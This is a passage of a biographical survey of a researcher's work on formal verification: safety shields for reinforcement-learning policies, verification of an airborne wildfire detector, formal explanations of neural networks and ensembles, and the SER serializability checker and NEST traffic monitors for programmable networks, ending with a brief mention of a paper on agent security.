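Unlike retraining, which changes a policy until it passes verification, a shield leaves the policy unchanged. It checks each action as the system runs and replaces any that would break a requirement. This guarantees safety even if the policy is flawed, but the checks take time at every step.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues reduced the computation needed for shielding by running the shield only where the policy might be unsafe. Amir and Corsi, who had moved to the University of California, Irvine, were again equal first authors. One of their two test tasks was Particle World, in which an agent moves around a plane and avoids obstacles. The five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs for each. A conventional shield prevented every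 collision but made the computation 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

The new method does most of its computation before the system runs. A sampling tool, ε-ProVe, divides the input space into regions and estimates which are safe. Marabou then checks the regions labeled safe and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe group. Since this can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions, a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger ones that the system can look up quickly. At run time, the shield switches on only when the current input falls inside a merged region. These regions may include some safe inputs, which adds running time but does not weaken the guarantee.

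In Particle World, the shield was active for 29 to 45 percent of the steps, and the total computing time fell by 41 to 65 percent compared with a conventional shield. Decisions still took at least 13 times as long as with no shield. Preparing each policy took about two hours of verification on a computing cluster. In the second task, robot navigation without a map, total computing time fell by 21 to 71 percent. But there the team skipped the Marabou step to save time and relied on the sampling estimates, so those figures have no formal guarantee.

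These shields had to handle numbers such as positions, but traditional methods for building shields work only with true-or-false statements. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, described how to build shields that handle numbers. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for requirements over time, with operators such as "always" and "next". The main co-authors were Andoni Rodríguez of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid and Amir, by then at Cornell.

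In the paper's example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system outputs y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, y must be at most x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the policy outputs 11 at the second step. The shield must replace 11 with 10, the only value that satisfies both rules.

The method replaces each numerical condition with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. An existing tool can then compute a safe strategy, which the shield translates back into numbers. A shield that follows a single strategy takes less time to compute than one that tracks all safe strategies, but it intervenes more and sometimes overrides harmless actions. Either kind can be set to choose the safe value nearest to the one the policy proposed.

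### The veriFIRE wildfire detector

The veriFIRE project applied verification to a commercial product, an airborne wildfire detector made by the Israeli defense company Elbit Systems. Infrared sensors film the ground, one neural network picks out suspicious spots, and a second decides whether each is a fire. All five authors contributed equally to *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), a short paper for the 2023 Formal Methods conference. They reported that potential clients had little interest in adversarial robustness, the property that verifiers usually check. Clients wanted to know that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. The researchers expressed this as a formal property but did not yet report any proofs.

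In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) reported results for the second network, which has about 92,000 parameters. Amir was the fifth of eight authors. The team used α,β-CROWN instead of Marabou. Their first property was that making a fire up to twice as strong must never push the network's score below its original value. To express this, they added a layer in front of the network that turns one number, the fire's strength, into the complete image, so the verifier had to search over that number instead of 1,250 pixel values.

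The second property concerned blur. A distant early fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over a five-by-five-pixel patch in a way that varies between sensors. The property requires the score to stay above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of position, blur and strength.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never lowers the score | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
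| The alarm survives blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

Each query concerned one recorded background. The paper's description of the blur experiment mentions 1,698 backgrounds, but its results add up to 2,011. All queries about strength finished within five minutes, while most queries about blur were unresolved after four hours.

Not all 877 counterexamples are missed fires, because a score can drop and still be above the alarm threshold. The first property is weaker than the 2022 version, which compared every pair of strengths, so a score that rises and then falls partway back would pass the new test but fail the old one. The 212 blur counterexamples are more serious because in those cases the score falls below the threshold. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to identify which backgrounds cause trouble and to retrain the network. They say verification needs to handle larger networks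 before it can become a standard part of development.

### Dependence on a model of the surroundings

A common objection to such proofs is that they depend on a description of the network's surroundings. If the description leaves out something that happens in practice, the system can fail despite the proof. The verifier may also report failures that do not matter if the description allows things that never happen.

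The robot study's collision queries allowed any combination of sensor readings within the stated limits, so they needed no model of the arena, but some combinations may never occur in a real room. To check that the failures were real, the team ran flagged policies on a physical Turtlebot and saw the unwanted behavior there too. In queries covering several steps, they considered only turns on the spot among fixed obstacles, where most of the next readings follow from the current ones. Without a map, they could not state the requirement that the robot eventually reaches its target, so they used the weaker loop properties instead.

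The objection applies more strongly to the spacecraft proofs. They rely on a simplified linear model of orbital motion that assumes a fixed mass and no sensor noise or thruster error. The second certificate condition requires V to fall by only one ten-millionth per step, which guarantees almost no margin for a craft whose motion differs slightly from the equations. Shields have a similar weakness because an engineer has to describe how each action changes the situation, which Corsi and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

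veriFIRE adds simulated fire signals to backgrounds from real flights. The sensor manufacturer's formula for blur was too complex for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained another small network to imitate it. In tests, the network's error stayed below the sensor's own noise, which makes it a reasonable substitute, but they have not proved that this holds for every input. They plan to verify the blur network as well.

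## Explaining neural networks and the move to Cornell, 2023 to 2026

A verifier can prove that a network meets a requirement, but an engineer may also want to know why the network made a particular decision. Amir worked on this question with Shahaf Bassan, who began a doctorate under Katz in January 2023. Popular explanation tools estimate which inputs mattered most, without guaranteeing that the estimate is right. A formal explanation is a set of input features with a proof that, as long as they keep their current values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take.

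For example, a network might have three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answer "go" if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. When all three are 1, the first two together are a formal explanation because they guarantee "go" whatever the third is. This explanation is minimal because dropping either input breaks the guarantee. The third input alone is also an explanation, and it is a minimum explanation because no smaller one exists.

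A verifier can check a proposed explanation in one query by fixing the chosen features and searching for an input that changes the output. To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all the features and tests them one at a time, dropping each one it can. That takes one query per feature, whereas finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many.

A common shortcut is to look for contrastive sets, which are sets of features that can change the output when altered. In the example, the smallest ones are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. An explanation must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, because otherwise changing the features it leaves out could change the output. The smallest set that meets this condition is a minimum explanation, which here is again the third input. The shortcut suits neural networks because small changes often alter their output, which makes small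 contrastive sets easy to find.

### Explaining a sequence of decisions

Earlier work on formal explanations dealt with single decisions, such as the classification of one image. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to runs of several steps. Bassan and Amir contributed equally to the paper, which was a runner-up for best paper at the FMCAD conference.

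An explanation of a run is a set of features for each step that, when fixed, force every action in the run for any sequence of states the environment allows. Suppose the invented network's inputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1), and the environment never changes the third input. Explaining each step separately gives two features, the third input at step one and the third input at step two. But fixing the third input at step one also fixes it at step two, so one feature explains the whole run.

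The team compared four ways of finding such explanations, all with Marabou as the verifier:

- The whole-run method chains one copy of the network per step, as whiRL does, and explains the chain as if it were a single decision. The queries soon become very large.
- The separate method explains each step alone and combines the results. It is fast but ignores what one step determines about the next.
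- The forward method removes features from the first step while keeping all later states fixed, then moves to the second step, and so on. The features it has kept already guarantee the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
- The backward method finds contrastive sets for each step, then checks whether the preceding steps could lead to those changes. It uses the results to compute a minimum explanation.

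The main test was GridWorld, in which an agent with eight inputs moves around obstacles on a grid. The team used 931 runs of up to 14 steps and allowed three hours per step. The averages below cover only the runs that each method solved.

| Goal | Method | Runs solved | Average time | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanation | Whole run | 98% | 304 s | 33 |
| Minimal explanation | Separate | 99.9% | 1 s | 34 |
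| Minimal explanation | Forward | 99.7% | 1 s | 18 |
| Minimum explanation | Whole run | 29.8% | 405 s | 14 |
| Minimum explanation | Separate | 98.3% | 4 s | 35 |
| Minimum explanation | Forward | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 7 |
| Minimum explanation | Backward | 99.7% | 39 s | 7 |

The separate method does not guarantee a minimal or minimum explanation for the whole run, even if it finds one for every step. Among the methods that do, the forward method was the best for minimal explanations and the backward method for minimum ones. In one eight-step run, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the agent's entire path. They were some of its position readings at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

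Results were similar on 647 runs of a Turtlebot, the robot from Amir's navigation study. Bassan and colleagues also tried popular heuristic tools, which could handle larger problems but often picked features that failed to guarantee the actions. The formal methods remain limited to small controllers, and the backward method can still take exponential time as runs get longer.

Under this definition, an explanation must hold for every combination of values of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur in practice, so it may contain more features than a user needs. In *Hard to Explain*, a 2024 ECAI conference paper, Amir, Bassan and Katz studied how hard it is to compute explanations restricted to inputs from the model's own distribution.

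### The cost of explaining ensembles

How hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the kind of model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared local explanations, which concern one decision, with global ones, which concern the model's behavior on all inputs. They proved that choosing a sufficient set of features is harder globally than locally for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The reverse is true for neural networks and decision trees. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper as a Spotlight in 2024.

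A year later, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, turned to ensembles. Amir had earlier used verification to choose the members of an ensemble of neural networks. The new paper concerned the cost of explaining what an ensemble decides when its members vote, and it covered decision trees and linear models as well. The team analyzed five questions that a user might ask about a decision:

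| Question | One tree | A fixed number of trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | Hard from two models |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change can alter the output? | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | Hard from two models |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Hard | Hard | Efficient | Hard, proved for five models |
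| If these features stay fixed, what share of inputs keeps the output? | Efficient | Efficient | Hard | Hard |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | Efficient | Efficient | Hard | Hard |

A method is "efficient" if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, and a problem is "hard" if no such method exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. The team assumed that features vary independently, as many practical tools do.

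The contrast between trees and linear models arises from what a few models can express together. A tree sends each input to one of its leaves, so k trees with m leaves each have at most m^k combinations of leaves, which a program can go through one by one. Three trees with 100 leaves each give up to a million combinations, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each give up to about 10^90, so the efficient results hold only for a fixed, small number of trees.

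For linear models, the proof starts from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to an exact target. If the target is 11, one linear model can test whether a sum is at least 11, and another whether it is at most 11. An input that passes both tests must have a sum of exactly 11, so a fast way to explain the pair would also solve subset-sum quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

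Bassan and colleagues proved that all five questions stay hard even when every member of the ensemble has a small, constant size, as long as the number of members can grow. They recommend using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Explaining a single neural network is already hard, and combining several does not change the complexity class, because one larger network can reproduce the whole ensemble. Bassan and colleagues credit some of the results for trees that vote by simple majority to independent work by Sebastian Ordyniak and colleagues.

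These are worst-case results, and as with verification, many models used in practice may still be manageable. The paper measures interpretability only by the time needed to compute an explanation, but a person might learn little from an explanation with hundreds of features, even if a program found it quickly.

### The doctorate and the post at Cornell

Amir completed the doctorate in 2024 with a thesis titled *Efficient and Scalable Verification of Safety-Critical Systems*, then joined Nate Foster at Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher. Foster develops languages and tools for programmable networks, in which operators can change the software that processes traffic. In 2025 Foster's lab announced that it would move to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in January 2026. Foster is now a professor there, but the lab's EPFL page lists Amir as a postdoctoral researcher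 at Cornell. The announcements of two talks in May 2026 are the latest confirmation of that post.

The biography for Amir's talk at the Weizmann Institute lists Rothschild, Fulbright, AI-Net and Charles Clore fellowships, a KLA Award and the ICML Spotlight. The Clore fellowship supported the doctorate, and the Fulbright was for postdoctoral work.

### Proving that concurrent requests do not interfere

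Amir's work at Cornell applies formal verification to ordinary programs instead of neural networks. A network switch or a database handles many requests at once, and these requests may read and change the same stored values. The system is serializable if every result of running requests concurrently could also have come from running them one after another. Violations can cause lost updates in a database or make packets loop in a network.

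Amir, Barbone and colleagues (2026) presented SER, a tool that either proves serializability or finds a counterexample. Their TACAS paper, *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems*, introduces the problem with three short programs, in which all requests share a variable X that starts at 0.

In the first program, a request sets X to 1, reads X, sets it back to 0 and returns the value it read. Nothing interrupts a request, so each returns 1 and the program is serializable.

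The second program adds a "yield" after the first instruction, which lets other requests run before the current one continues. Suppose request A sets X to 1 and yields. Request B then runs to completion, returns 1 and leaves X at 0. When A resumes, it reads 0 and returns 0. No serial run can produce that answer, so the program is not serializable.

The third program keeps the yield but adds a lock, a second shared variable L. Before touching X, a request waits until L is 0 and then sets it to 1. It sets L back to 0 when it has finished with X. Other requests may still run during the yield, but they can only wait, so every request returns 1 and the program is serializable again.

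Testing every order of events for two requests, or even ten, could miss a fault that appears only with more. SER covers any number of requests, each running for any number of steps. Ahmed Bouajjani and colleagues had already proved that a program can decide whether such faults can occur when the stored values have finitely many states. According to Amir and colleagues, SER is the first implementation of such a check.

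### Counting requests with a Petri net

The method translates a program into a Petri net, a model made of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. SER uses one place for each state of the shared variables, one for each point an unfinished request can reach, and one for each possible answer. Requests at the same point with the same local values are interchangeable, so the net only tracks how many there are, and a place can hold any number of tokens.

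For the second program, a slightly simplified net reaches the faulty result as follows:

| Event | Value of X | Requests not started | Requests paused at the yield | Answers of 1 | Answers of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two requests arrive | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both set X to 1 and yield | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One resumes and finishes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other resumes and finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

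SER also computes which totals of answers serial runs can produce. For this program, they can produce any number of 1s and no 0s. SER then checks whether the net can reach a state with no unfinished requests and a total outside that set, which here means at least one answer of 0. The last row is such a state. If the net can reach no such state, the program is serializable.

SER supports either verdict with evidence that can be checked separately. For a faulty program, it returns the sequence of events, which the user can replay. For a serializable one, it returns an invariant, as whiRL 2.0 could for controllers, and this invariant rules out all the forbidden totals. For the program with the lock, the invariant could be that at most one request is past the lock and that X is 1 whenever that request is paused, which implies that no request ever reads 0.

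In the worst case, the time needed to decide what a Petri net can reach can grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. The team therefore added four techniques to shrink the problem. One removes the parts of the net that the initial state can't reach or that can't affect the forbidden totals. The other three keep the description of the serial totals compact.

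Amir and colleagues tested SER on 47 programs with a limit of 500 seconds each. It solved 26 of the 27 serializable programs and 19 of the 20 non-serializable ones. The median time for the solved programs was 1.9 seconds, and the average was 33 seconds. In the examples based on networks and similar systems, SER took longer to prove programs serializable than to find counterexamples. It found the fault in one firewall model in 8 seconds but took more than four minutes to prove another serializable. It found a fault in a banking program in 75 seconds and timed out on a serializable version.

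No standard set of test programs existed, so the team wrote its own. Some model real problems, including a bug that caused duplicate-key errors in the database CockroachDB. SER automatically found the faulty behavior in that model. The results show that the method can handle small models of realistic systems, but not that it can analyze their full code. SER requires the shared and local values to have finitely many states, and it can't represent exchanges more complex than one request and one response, such as streaming. The Petri net checker it relies on may also fail to find a proof when one exists.

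### Monitoring traffic and securing AI agents

SER analyzes a model before a system runs. *NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026), an ECOOP paper with Amir as third of six authors, describes a way to check messages while a system is running. An engineer specifies which messages each program may send and receive, and in what order. NEST turns this specification into rules for programmable switches, which act as monitors and drop packets that violate it. The rules allow for packets that arrive out of order, and Larsen and colleagues proved for their formal model that the monitors do not reject messages from programs that follow the specification. All traffic must pass through a monitored switch, and each message must fit in one packet. The team evaluated NEST on an emulated network.

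Both projects fit the research agenda that Amir presented in Israel in May 2026, at the Technion and then the Weizmann Institute. His talk, *A Semantic Approach to Verifying Programmable Networks*, covered concurrency safety, traffic monitoring and recovery from failures. Its premise was that programmable networks are easier to extend but harder to reason about, and that defining precisely what network programs mean can support stronger guarantees.

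The same month, Amir and 13 co-authors argued in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that the system surrounding an AI agent's model should enforce limits on what the agent can do, rather than relying on the model alone for security. They excluded deception within models and existential risk from their argument.
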